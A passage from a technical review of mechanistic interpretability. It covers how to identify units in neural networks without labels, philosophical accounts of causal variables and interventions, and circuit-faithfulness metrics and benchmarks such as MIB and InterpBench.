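
Sun and Toneva first tested this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for judging whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. The score was high for networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

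Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the John and Mary task. Earlier researchers had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one across the Pythia models. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Some pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva do not have a firm explanation.

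If the test is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the result to a larger one. But the test shows only that two models share an algorithm, not what the algorithm is. Sun and Toneva created the language-model variants using circuits that other researchers had already found. If a different circuit is equally valid, using it could have led to different variants and perhaps a different score.

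They also prove bounds relating the similarity of activations to the equivalence of interpretations. Apart from some error terms, a large difference between the activations rules out a close equivalence. Similar activations guarantee equivalence only if the interpretations leave little freedom in how a network can implement them. That freedom depends on which alignment maps are allowed. If any map is allowed, Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that almost any network implements almost any algorithm for the task, and the "not both" and "one alone" algorithms would count as equivalent.

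## Whether a unit can be identified before anyone knows what it represents

The variables of an algorithm, such as "A or B", have a meaning before anyone looks for them in a network. A researcher could also find a unit first and then ask what it represents.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. The post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* mentions an image classifier that might use fur to distinguish animals from objects. Fur would be the content, and the vehicle would be whatever part of the network encodes it. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, researchers use the word "feature" for both, which makes it easy to confuse a question about where something is in a network with a question about what it means.

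Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that the vehicle is what interacts with the rest of the system. Later layers multiply and add the numbers they receive, and the results don't depend on what anyone thinks the numbers stand for. This is the main reason to think that researchers can identify a vehicle before knowing what it represents, much as linguists can establish that p and b contrast without defining "pin".

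Pierucci and colleagues distinguish designation from interpretation. Designating a unit means specifying which internal structure is under study, for instance by giving its coordinates or the procedure that isolates it. Interpreting it means saying what distinction it encodes in human terms.

Suppose a researcher finds a direction u in the residual stream of a language model after layer 10. Activations have a large component along u in the middle of some recipes, some court judgments and some chess commentaries, and nobody can say what these passages have in common. Adding a fixed amount of u shortens the model's next sentence by four words on average, while adding random vectors of the same length shortens it by at most half a word.

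The researcher has designated u without interpreting it. Pierucci and colleagues recommend several checks before accepting such a unit:

- **Fresh data.** The researcher should choose the unit and the outcome on one set of texts, then test them on another with a fixed procedure. Someone who tries 1,000 directions and 20 outcomes makes 20,000 comparisons, so about 20 of them will produce a result that has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring by accident.
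- **A justified baseline.** The researcher needs a reason for the replacement value, since setting a unit to zero may not remove whatever it represents.
- **Matched controls.** Random directions of the same size, and checks that the text is still fluent, help to separate an effect of this unit from general disruption.

The outcome doesn't have to be familiar. Pierucci and colleagues give the example of a unit that makes the first and fifteenth words more likely to both contain the letter "a". Anyone can count how often this happens without knowing why a model would do it.

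In research on animal communication, neural networks have found structure in recordings without labels for what the sounds mean. One network learned the notes, syllables and phrases of canary song, and another recovered the signature whistles of dolphins. These examples show that units can emerge without labels, but they are weaker evidence about units with unfamiliar content, because people already recognised syllables and signature whistles and could check the results against them.

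### More distinctions than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also argue that a network has room for more distinctions than people can describe. They treat a property as a set of internal states. The property "the subject is plural", for example, is the set of states in which the network treats the subject as plural. If Z is the set of all possible states at one place in the network, the possible properties at that place are the subsets of Z, and P(Z) is the set of all these subsets.

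A description is a finite string of symbols. One could list all such strings in order of length, so there are at most as many descriptions as whole numbers. Cantor's theorem implies that an infinite set has more subsets than that:

number of descriptions ≤ |ℕ| < |P(Z)|.

Some properties therefore have no description. But real networks store numbers with limited precision, so Z has a finite number of states, N, and there are 2^N properties. With only 300 states, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ properties. Each can be described by listing its states, but most have no description much shorter than that list.

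This argument concerns possible distinctions, not the ones a trained network uses. Nearly all subsets of Z are arbitrary collections of states. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and require a representation to track some regularity and take part in the network's computation. Which distinctions meet that requirement is an empirical question.

The argument also makes the wrong distinction for their purposes. If a property has no finite description, nobody can designate it either, because a procedure for locating it would be a finite description. The direction u can be described. "States whose component along u is above 3" is a description, though it leaves the meaning of u unknown. Counting subsets cannot settle the relevant question, which is whether models use distinctions for which people have no concept.

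Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture the opposite in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless this principle is true. If a unit such as u resisted interpretation for a long time, that would be some evidence against the principle, but it would not refute it, since somebody might find the right concept later.

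### Where human knowledge enters

Pierucci and colleagues ask why researchers keep finding familiar concepts such as refusal, truth and grammatical number when a network could organise information in so many ways. They compare this to Enrico Fermi's question about why nobody has seen any aliens, and suggest that researchers have mostly looked for concepts they already had. Probes need labelled examples. Network Dissection, a method for image models, compares units with a fixed vocabulary of visual concepts. Persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, start from a written description of the trait. Even when researchers train a dictionary without labels, they usually judge it by whether people can name the features in it.

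This bias would explain why published units have names even if many units in the models do not. But researchers would also find mostly familiar concepts if those were the only concepts the models used, so this pattern is not evidence that unfamiliar ones exist.

Human knowledge can enter the study of u in at least four places, one of which is the choice of the two inputs to contrast. Someone who chooses the pair "manager" and "managers" already has grammatical number in mind. The researcher could instead use u to find a pair, by taking a passage in which u is strongly active, trying replacements for one word at a time, and keeping the replacement that lowers u's activation the most. The original and altered passages then differ in one word, and nobody has to decide beforehand what the difference means. The researcher still assumes that one word is the right amount to change.

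The choice of output measure can also involve an assumption about what matters. Using the logit difference between "is" and "are" presupposes that grammatical number matters. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is more neutral because it compares the whole distribution over next tokens before and after the patch, but it still weights some changes more than others. If one token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the divergence is about 30 times as large as when another's rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, although the second change is tenfold. A unit that affects only rare words could easily go unnoticed.

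Supervised methods also use a proposed algorithm to predict the output of each intervention. Nobody has proposed one for u, so the researcher has no predicted outputs to compare with the results and cannot calculate interchange-intervention accuracy. This weakens the evidence, because an effect is better evidence when someone predicted it. The researcher can partly make up for this by predicting from earlier results, for example that adding u to new passages will again shorten the next sentence by about four words.

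The researcher also chooses a level of description by looking for a direction rather than a head, a subspace or a group of layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues that there may be no single correct level. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is more truly the mechanism than the others. Williams and colleagues suggest in the paper that a way of dividing up a network should be judged by how well it supports prediction and intervention. By that standard, u could be one of several acceptable units.

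These choices show that identifying a unit requires assumptions, but not that it requires knowing what the unit u represents, because a researcher can choose a site, a size of change and a measure of the output without that knowledge.

### Searching with and without labels

The methods for finding units differ in how much the researcher has to supply.

| Method | What the researcher supplies | When a label is needed |
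|---|---|---|
| Probe or written pairs | Examples sorted by a property | Before the search |
| Distributed alignment search | An algorithm with named variables | Before the search |
| Sparse dictionary | A site, a dictionary size and a sparsity rule | Only to describe the latents |
| Search for large effects | A site, a size of change and a measure of the output | Only to describe the direction |

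Learning a dictionary requires no labels, but it assumes that only a few latents are active at once. A search for large effects requires neither labels nor this assumption. For a small change v to an activation h, the output changes by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to h. The search looks for the direction v of length 1 that makes Jv as long as possible.

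The direction with the largest effect may not be a unit. Suppose a network computes x and y separately and outputs x + y. Moving by 1 along x or y changes the output by 1, but moving by 1 along (1, 1)/√2 changes it by about 1.41. A search for the largest effect would therefore choose a mixture of the two variables.

The result also depends on which changes count as equal in size. If the output is the pair (3x, y), a change of 1 in x has three times the effect of a change of 1 in y, so the search selects x. But if x usually varies by 0.1 and y by 1, their usual changes have effects of 0.3 and 1, and a search that measured changes relative to usual variation would select y. Nothing in the network determines which measure is right.

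Large effects can also come from pathways that normal inputs never activate, such as the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues found. A search without labels is particularly prone to this problem because it favors any direction that changes the output. Pierucci and colleagues describe their proposal as a framework for identifying and testing candidates rather than a complete algorithm for discovering them.

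### Choosing a variable with a definite effect

Identifying u may still require specifying an outcome, even if it doesn't require knowing what u represents. Woodward (2015) notes in *The Problem of Variable Choice* that the conclusions of many causal inference methods depend on which variables a researcher uses, and argues that some choices are better than others.

According to *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Woodward and several other philosophers and scientists hold that a variable X is suitable for studying an effect on Y only if there are well-defined interventions on X with respect to Y. The paper's published version (2022) proposes that an intervention is well-defined if the effect of interest is well-defined and the intervention is a suitable means of identifying it. On this view, a variable can be judged suitable only relative to a particular effect.

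Total cholesterol is a standard example of a bad variable. It is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have different effects on the heart. In a simplified version from Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, the average heart-disease score is

2 × LDL − HDL.

Raising total cholesterol has no single effect on the score. An increase of 1 raises the score by 2 if it comes from LDL and lowers it by 1 if it comes from HDL.

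The direction u could have the same defect. It might combine one direction that is active in recipes with another that is active in chess commentaries. Adding u raises both, so the four-word effect would result from mixing them in fixed proportions. Swaps along u cannot reveal this, because they transfer only an amount of u, and equal amounts have the same effect whether they come from a recipe or a chess commentary. To detect the mixture, the researcher would have to copy a larger subspace containing u, first from a recipe and then from a chess commentary, and compare the effects on the same base passage.

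### Defining a variable by its effects

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, go further and define variables by their effects. They start with raw pixels and a behaviour T, such as a person pressing a button. Two images belong to the same causal class if changing the current image into either of them would make T equally likely:

P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)).

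man(I = i) means changing the pixels to image i and leaving everything else alone. The visual cause of T is the variable whose value is an image's causal class, and nobody has to name the classes in advance.

In their example, a hidden cause H makes a vertical bar appear in the image and also makes T more likely. A horizontal bar makes T more likely by itself. Suppose the probability of T is 0.1, plus 0.5 if there is a horizontal bar and 0.3 if H is present, and that H is present half the time.

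| Image contains | Probability of T when observed | Probability of T after someone creates the image |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical bar | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal bar | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Both bars | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The vertical bar predicts T, but drawing one does not affect T because it does not bring about H. The images therefore fall into four classes by observation but only two by intervention. Chalupka and colleagues prove that, for almost all models with a given set of observational classes, each causal class consists of one or more whole observational classes, as it does here. An experimenter can therefore group images by observation and then manipulate only one from each group. An exception would occur if the two bars each went with an increase of 0.4 in the probability of T. Images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would then share an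 observed probability of 0.5 but have different effects.

Chalupka and colleagues say the framework also applies to other collections of small variables that someone can manipulate, including neural recordings. In a language model, the activation at one site could replace the image, and the next verb could replace T. A trace of plural number that later layers ignore would be like the vertical bar. It would predict the verb because the plural subject also affects the verb by another route.

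They also distinguish causing from constituting. Pixels make up a horizontal bar rather than cause it, so nobody can change the bar without changing pixels. In the same way, u is made up of the residual stream's entries rather than being an extra part of the model, so every intervention on u is an intervention on those entries.

This approach requires a choice of behaviour, T, but no label for the unit, and a different T gives different classes of activations. The activations for "managers" and "dogs" may belong to the same class if T is whether the next verb is plural, but almost certainly do not if T is the whole distribution over next words. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) notes that the resulting variables may be barely coarser than the raw ones. This seems likely in a language model, where almost any change to an activation slightly alters some probability, so a researcher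 would have to decide which differences to ignore.

Once someone has made these choices, the classes are not arbitrary, because the system determines which states have the same effect. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* therefore treats the existence of larger-scale causes as an empirical question.

Grouping states by their final effect can still miss units. In the network that computes "p and q", the states (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) all give "false", so they form a single class, and the only variable identified is "p and q". The researcher can recover p and q as separate variables by also testing how each state responds to a further swap. For example, setting q to 1 makes (1, 0) give "true", but (0, 1) still gives "false". To find parts inside a computation, a researcher has to specify these further interventions as well as an outcome.

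### When a change counts as an intervention

Identifying a unit by its effects risks circularity. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with a dialogue between Omar and Sofia. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, and his data are equally compatible with A causing B and B causing A. Sofia is sure that A causes B, and she predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, the distribution of A will stay the same.

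Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A becomes 1. Sofia says he must have intervened on A as well, so this was not the intervention she meant. He keeps trying until B is 5 and A has its original distribution, and Sofia says she was right.

Her prediction could not have failed, because she would accept only actions that left A unchanged. Even if B caused A, she would have taken the same result as proof that it did not. Yet her demand seems natural, because in the mathematics of causal models, an intervention on B changes how B gets its value and leaves every other mechanism alone.

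Jørgensen and colleagues define an "interpretation" as a rule for deciding which actions in the world count as which interventions in a model. One such rule counts an action as an intervention only if its results match what the model predicts for that intervention. They prove that under this rule, every causal model that fits the ordinary observations passes every experimental test.

The same thing could happen with u. Suppose the researcher claims that raising u shortens the next sentence, but in some chess commentaries raising u lengthens it. The researcher might reply that the patch disturbed another unit in those cases and so was not a proper intervention on u. This may be true, since interventions can be fat-handed. But if the only evidence of a disturbance is that the prediction failed, no result could count against the claim.

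### Escaping the circle

Jørgensen and colleagues show that the circular rule follows from four requirements that all seem reasonable:

- **Matching results.** If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- **No double reading.** An action does not count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- **Independence.** Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model includes.
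- **No new dependencies.** An action that creates statistical dependencies that the model's graph rules out does not count as an intervention.

Any rule that meets all four is the circular one, at least for actions that change the distribution of the variables. A researcher who wants to be able to discover that a model is wrong has to give up at least one of the four.

If we drop the requirement about matching results, we can adopt a rule that accepts only perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from its normal causes. Suppose someone claims that total cholesterol causes heart disease, and a diet raises average LDL by 1. The model predicts that the average heart-disease score will rise by 0.5, but it rises by 2. Under the circular rule, a defender could say that the diet also changed how heart disease responds to cholesterol. Under the stricter rule, the defender can't say this, because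 the score still varies with cholesterol and so hasn't been cut off from its normal causes. The diet counts as an intervention on cholesterol alone, and the model is wrong.

Another rule allows double readings. Under this rule, Omar's first action counts as an intervention on B even though A changed too, so it refutes Sofia's model. But it would count as refuting her model even if she were right and Omar had simply been careless.

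A compromise is to count only the simplest action that sets a variable to the chosen value. If people in a study of smoking also took up exercise to protect their hearts, the study would not measure the effect of smoking. The rule excludes this case because taking up both is not the simplest way to start smoking. However, it drops the requirements about matching results and double readings, and which actions count then depends on how one measures simplicity.

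Jørgensen and colleagues show this with six positions, with 1, 2 and 3 on the left and 4, 5 and 6 on the right. Odd-numbered positions give a reward and even-numbered positions give a penalty, so a model based on ordinary behaviour predicts that going left earns a reward two thirds of the time. This prediction is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three left positions at random. If the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, the person always goes to position 2, which is one step closer than 1 and 3, and always gets the penalty.

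One can also give up either of the remaining requirements. Without the independence requirement, an action that fits no modelled intervention exactly can count as whichever one comes first in a chosen ranking, so the answer changes with the list of interventions. Giving up the requirement about new dependencies helps only if the model's graph leaves out some connection. It would not help with A and B, because Sofia's graph already connects the only two variables.

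Researchers who patch activations are better placed than Omar, because they know exactly which numbers they changed. They can also fix the rule beforehand, for example that an intervention on u replaces the component along u and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. This rule drops the requirement about matching results, because a different change with the same consequences would not count as an intervention on u. But it also prevents researchers from explaining away a failed prediction about u by deciding afterwards that they had not intervened on u.

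The rule is still a choice, because the smallest change that raises the component along u by a given amount depends on how one measures size. Adding u is the smallest by the ordinary measure, but if one measures size relative to how much each coordinate normally varies, the smallest change generally points in a different direction. The flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues studied put the researcher close to Sofia's position, because the researcher can choose the patched activation for each swap so that the algorithm's prediction comes out right.

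The choice becomes harder for less precise interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that a developer might try to make a language model more honest by training it on human feedback, or by using a written set of principles. No established convention determines whether these count as the same intervention on honesty.

### What a swap can test without a label

Even a unit with reliable effects may not represent anything. Harding proposes three criteria for activations to represent a property Z. The activations must carry information about Z, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent Z. These criteria closely match the conditions that Millière and Buckner take from the philosophical literature.

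Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than as strict conditions. All three mention Z, a set of labels given in advance, such as noun and verb. Harding's framework also includes a task with a measure of how good each output is.

Without a label, the researcher can show that u varies reliably from one text to another, and so carries information about something. This is trivial, because every unit carries perfect information about whether a text gives that unit a high value. For the same reason, no unit could ever misrepresent that property. The information criterion is a substantive test only if someone can specify the property independently of the unit.

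A swap gives better evidence of use. If copying the component along u changes the model's performance on a task, the model depends on the difference between the two values. Use in Harding's full sense requires that the model uses the information about a particular property. The swap does not establish this, because the passages that give u a high value may have several things in common, and the swap transfers all of them together.

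A researcher might be able to detect misrepresentation without knowing what a unit represents, by using the model's task as the standard of correctness. A label would otherwise seem necessary, since an activation is wrong only relative to what it should have represented. Harding imagines a BERT model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher who had never heard of nouns and verbs might still find that replacing the unit's value with the one from "John danced dances across the room" corrects the classification.

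This would be only a clue, because a patch that simply pushed the model towards answering "grammatical" would also correct this error, though it would cause errors on ungrammatical sentences. There is no such clue for u, because a shorter sentence is neither right nor wrong until someone names a task for which length matters.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation criterion because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that tying the criteria to one task makes claims about representation less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the misrepresentation criterion redundant for its own purposes. Neither objection removes the need for a label, because the information criterion still refers to a property, and the belief standards replace misrepresentation with accuracy, which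 requires knowing which statements are true.

Suppose someone eventually notices that the recipes, judgments and chess commentaries all describe situations with no real choice about the next step. The eggs have to go in before the mixture cools, the court has to dismiss the appeal, and the player has to recapture. The researcher can now write minimal pairs that vary this property deliberately, such as two chess positions that differ by one pawn, where one allows a single legal reply and the other allows two. The researcher can also look for mistakes by testing whether u is high when a commentator calls a move forced but the position shows that it was not.

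## How identified units are validated

To validate a circuit, researchers usually replace everything outside it and run the network. If the circuit contains the parts that produce the behaviour, the output should change little. Few circuits pass this test completely. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

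### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's output in this test. The interpretability benchmark *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) calculates it the way Marks and colleagues did for circuits of latents. If the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 0.5 with every component replaced and 2.9 for the circuit, faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8.

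Faithfulness can exceed 1. GPT-2 small has negative name movers, which lower the score of the right name. A circuit that leaves them out might have a logit difference of 4.1, for a faithfulness of 1.2. That is a good result if the goal is to find the components that help the model perform the task, but a value of 1 is better if the goal is to explain what the model does.

A circuit is complete if it includes everything the network uses for the behaviour. A faithful circuit can be incomplete. For example, a circuit with GPT-2's name movers but not its backup heads may reproduce the model's output well. But if a researcher removes the name movers, the circuit fails, while the full model still chooses the right name.

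A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary. Removing components one at a time is a poor test of minimality, because either input of an OR gate would seem unnecessary while the other remained. Wang and colleagues instead tested whether each component makes a difference once some other part of the circuit is removed.

Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing a circuit with random sets of components of the same size, and measuring its specificity:

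specificity = effect on the target behaviour / total effect on the target and control behaviours.

If disabling a circuit lowers the score by 3 on its own task and by 1.5 on each of two control tasks, its specificity is 3/(3 + 1.5 + 1.5) = 0.5. Without this check, a component that the model needs for almost everything could look like part of a circuit for one task.

### Comparing methods at different circuit sizes

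A larger circuit is usually more faithful, so comparing two methods at a single size can be misleading. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. Writing f(k) for the faithfulness of a circuit with a fraction k of the connections, they calculate two scores:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that perform the task better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits are from matching the model, so 0 is best. If faithfulness is 0 for circuits with up to half the connections and then rises linearly to 1, CPR is 0.25 and CMD is 0.75. Random circuits in GPT-2 also have a CMD of 0.75 on the John and Mary task, while the best methods reach 0.02 or 0.03.

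CMD gives very little weight to small circuits, which matter most to anyone who wants to read the circuit. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with up to 2% of the connections, and everything with 5% or more, would also have a CMD of about 0.03, so these almost perfect scores don't show that the small circuits work.

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) did best on average. It estimates the effect of patching each connection, or edge, by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Patching every edge and measuring the effect directly did not always do better. The CMD of this method was 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for it because it is slow, and they note that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

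The choice of replacement value also affected the ranking. For ordinary edge attribution patching (EAP) in GPT-2, CMD was 0.03 with matched prompts and 0.29 with mean activations. Matched prompts did better partly because the test also used them.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reports on a competition on the same benchmark, with eight new methods for finding circuits. One team had noticed that an edge's estimated effect can be positive in one sample of prompts and negative in another, so it recalculated the effects on many resamples of the data and discarded edges whose sign was unstable. The team's combined method had a CMD of 0.03 on a set of easy science questions with Gemma-2, but 0.45 on simple multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, where EAP had 0.09.

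Another team averaged the scores of several methods, which gave a CPR of 2.43 in GPT-2 on the John and Mary task, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG and 2.30 for real patching. A CPR above 2 means that the circuits' outputs favor the right name much more strongly than the full model's do. Such circuits are useful for finding components that help with the task, but they do not match the full model's behavior. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best and that the choice depends on the evaluation score.

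### Networks with a known circuit

The scores described so far compare a circuit's output with the model's. Researchers can't check the circuit itself in an ordinary language model, because they don't know the correct circuit. They have therefore built networks whose circuits they know. Tracr, for instance, translates a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. InterpBench is a collection of semi-synthetic transformers, each with a specified circuit.

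Mueller and colleagues trained a similar network for the John and Mary task and scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen edge from the circuit above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
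| EAP with mean activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP with matched prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Real patching had the best CMD in GPT-2 but ranked the edges of the known circuit worse than chance, while mean activations did well on the known circuit and badly in GPT-2. These results come from different networks, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but they are a reason to doubt that a method that reproduces behaviour well has found the right edges.

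Even a known circuit can be hard to specify as a list of edges. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with the InterpBench circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* In one network, the benchmark's own graph translated into 30 edges, but keeping everything the circuit's components contribute required 587. A method that returned only the 30 edges could look right or wrong depending on which list the researcher compared it with.

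Geng and colleagues then ran EAP-IG 30 times on each of ten InterpBench networks, using different prompts each time and keeping a circuit the same size as the network's known circuit. They replaced all activations outside each circuit with activations from other prompts and measured how often the answer still matched the full model's. On average, the EAP-IG circuits matched the model more often than the known circuit in nine networks, and equally often in the tenth. In one network, 30 different circuits each matched the model 100% of the time, compared with 97.78% for the known circuit.

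None of those 30 circuits can be the known circuit, yet all of them reproduce the behaviour better than it does. A test of behaviour would therefore rank any of them above the correct one.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues mainly asked whether selecting circuits by faithfulness can lead to the wrong one even when a better one is available. They compared only circuits of the same size, so that no circuit could score higher just by including more of the model. They used the InterpBench networks and four tasks with published circuits: the John and Mary task, the greater-than task, completing acronyms and completing Python documentation.

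They gave each circuit S two scores, using a different set of 100 prompts for each:

F(S) = −(average KL divergence of the circuit's output distribution from the model's)

Q(S) = proportion of answers that agree with the model's.

F measures faithfulness, and Q is the behavioural measure it is compared with. For the greater-than task, Q is the proportion of valid end years. Geng and colleagues call a pair of circuits misranked if one has the higher F and the other has the higher Q.

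They first made new circuits without a search method, by swapping some components of each reference circuit for components outside it. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, F misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits in the four tasks, and between 0.7% and 16.3% in InterpBench. Using zeros as replacements raised the rate for the greater-than task from 4.4% to 53.4%. In those misranked pairs, the circuit that F ranked higher had a Q 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

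Geng and colleagues then compared circuits that automated methods had found, running each method 30 times per task. These are the results for the four tasks with published circuits, with replacement activations from other prompts:

| Method | How it selects edges | Pairs misranked | Average loss of Q when misranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Estimates each edge's effect from a gradient | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
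| EAP-IG | Averages the gradient over several points | 24.4% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | Patches edges and discards those with little effect | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| Edge-SP | Learns which edges to keep by gradient descent | 13.2% | 1.96 points |

Choosing at random would misrank about half of the pairs that differ, so faithfulness is still informative. The losses are also only one or two percentage points, or one or two of the 100 test prompts, so some of these pairs might change order with a different set of prompts. The failures with zero replacement are harder to dismiss because the losses are often larger. Among the edited circuits for the four tasks, 10,607 of the 16,234 pairs misranked with zeros lost at least 5 percentage points, compared with 333 of 2,879 with activations from other prompts.

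Some misranking is also expected because F and Q measure different things. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.52 and "John" 0.48, while one circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51 and another gives them 0.80 and 0.20. F ranks the first circuit higher because its KL divergence is about 0.002, compared with about 0.196 for the second, but Q ranks the second higher because the first wrongly makes "John" more likely than "Mary". Geng and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They also tried two other faithfulness measures, based on differences in logits and in probabilities, which misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of the pairs from the automated methods.

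One proposed explanation for misleadingly high circuit scores is context distortion. Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it. The circuit may then score well because it copes with the replacement values, rather than because it works as it does in the intact model.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that F had misranked on both sets of prompts and that differed in Q by at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged but restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded edges. For each pair, they tried up to ten random sets of edges at each of five sizes. In 96 of the 100 pairs, restoring at least one of these sets of edges made F rank the circuit with the higher Q first, both on the prompts used in the search and on the other set of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of edges, typically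 17 edges, was enough.

This shows that the ranking of two circuits can depend on a small part of their context. It is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original mistake, because each pair had up to 50 chances to reverse. The second set of prompts rules out reversals that depended on particular prompts, but many changes of context might reorder two closely matched circuits. Measuring how often the same search can overturn a correct ranking would help. Geng and colleagues also point out that a restored signal may supply information that the circuit could not compute alone.

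Like the score it is used to judge, Q replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, so the circuit it rates as better is better only in that altered context. By this measure, the published circuit for Python documentation agrees with the model on just 34% of answers, which could mean that the circuit is incomplete or that the replacements disrupt it. Some replacement is unavoidable, because with nothing replaced every circuit would give exactly the model's output. Geng and colleagues describe isolating a circuit without distorting its context as an open problem.

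### Benchmarks for variables and features

*MIB* also tests methods that look for a variable within an activation. For one task, it takes the country, continent and language of cities from RAVEL, a benchmark for separating an entity's attributes from one another. Suppose the researcher has found a subspace for a city's country and copies it from a run on Tokyo into a run on Paris. The model's output should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. Half of the test prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half ask about another, so copying the whole activation does badly.

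These scores are the percentage of swaps that had the expected result, averaged across the layers of Llama-3.1. The last row comes from the 2025 competition.

| What the researchers swapped | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder latents | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Selected entries of the activation | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| Subspace from distributed alignment search (DAS) | 75 | 58 | 63 |
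| Subspace from DAS with a nonlinear step in training | 84 | 70 | 72 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that dictionary latents are no better than the entries of the activation vector for finding known variables. DAS has an advantage in this test because it uses labels to learn directions for the variable being tested, whereas the dictionaries learned their latents without labels. The result is therefore not evidence against using dictionaries to discover variables nobody has proposed.

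Arad and colleagues are cautious about the gains in the last row. A more flexible version with a small neural network scored almost the same, and they warn that such methods can find variables that are not in the model, as Sutter and colleagues showed. The concern may be less serious here because that version used its nonlinear step only during training, but they still ask for more controls.

These tests take the right answer from a proposed algorithm. For RAVEL, the algorithm stores country and language separately. If a model instead worked out the language from the country, an accurate swap of the country would change the language too, and the benchmark would mark the swap as wrong.

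In an addition task, too, a low score could mean that the method failed or that the proposed algorithm was wrong. To compute 17 + 25, the algorithm carries a 1 from the units to the tens. Copying the carry from 30 + 47, where there is none, should change the answer from 42 to 32. On average, DAS produced the expected answer in only 54% of cases in Llama-3.1, and no method did better than chance in Gemma-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it nonlinearly.

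Two other benchmarks do not require an algorithm. AxBench tests how well a method can steer a model's text towards a given concept. Mueller and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders did poorly on it compared with simple baselines. SAEBench is only for sparse autoencoders and combines measures of reconstruction with practical tasks such as removing gender bias.

| Benchmark | What it evaluates | What counts as the right answer |
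|---|---|---|
| InterpBench | Circuits | The circuit supplied with the network |
| *MIB*, circuits | Circuits | The full model's preference between two answers |
| *MIB*, variables, including RAVEL | Subspaces, entries and latents | The output that a proposed algorithm predicts |
| AxBench | Steering methods | Text that expresses the given concept |
| SAEBench | Sparse autoencoders | Accurate reconstruction and success on practical tasks |

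Of these, only InterpBench compares the proposed unit with a mechanism specified in advance, but its networks are simpler than trained language models. Geng and colleagues found that 8.7% of pairs from automated methods were misranked in InterpBench, compared with 18.0% in the four other tasks, so success on known circuits may not extend beyond them.

### Controls

A high score is informative only if the same test gives a low score when there is nothing to find.

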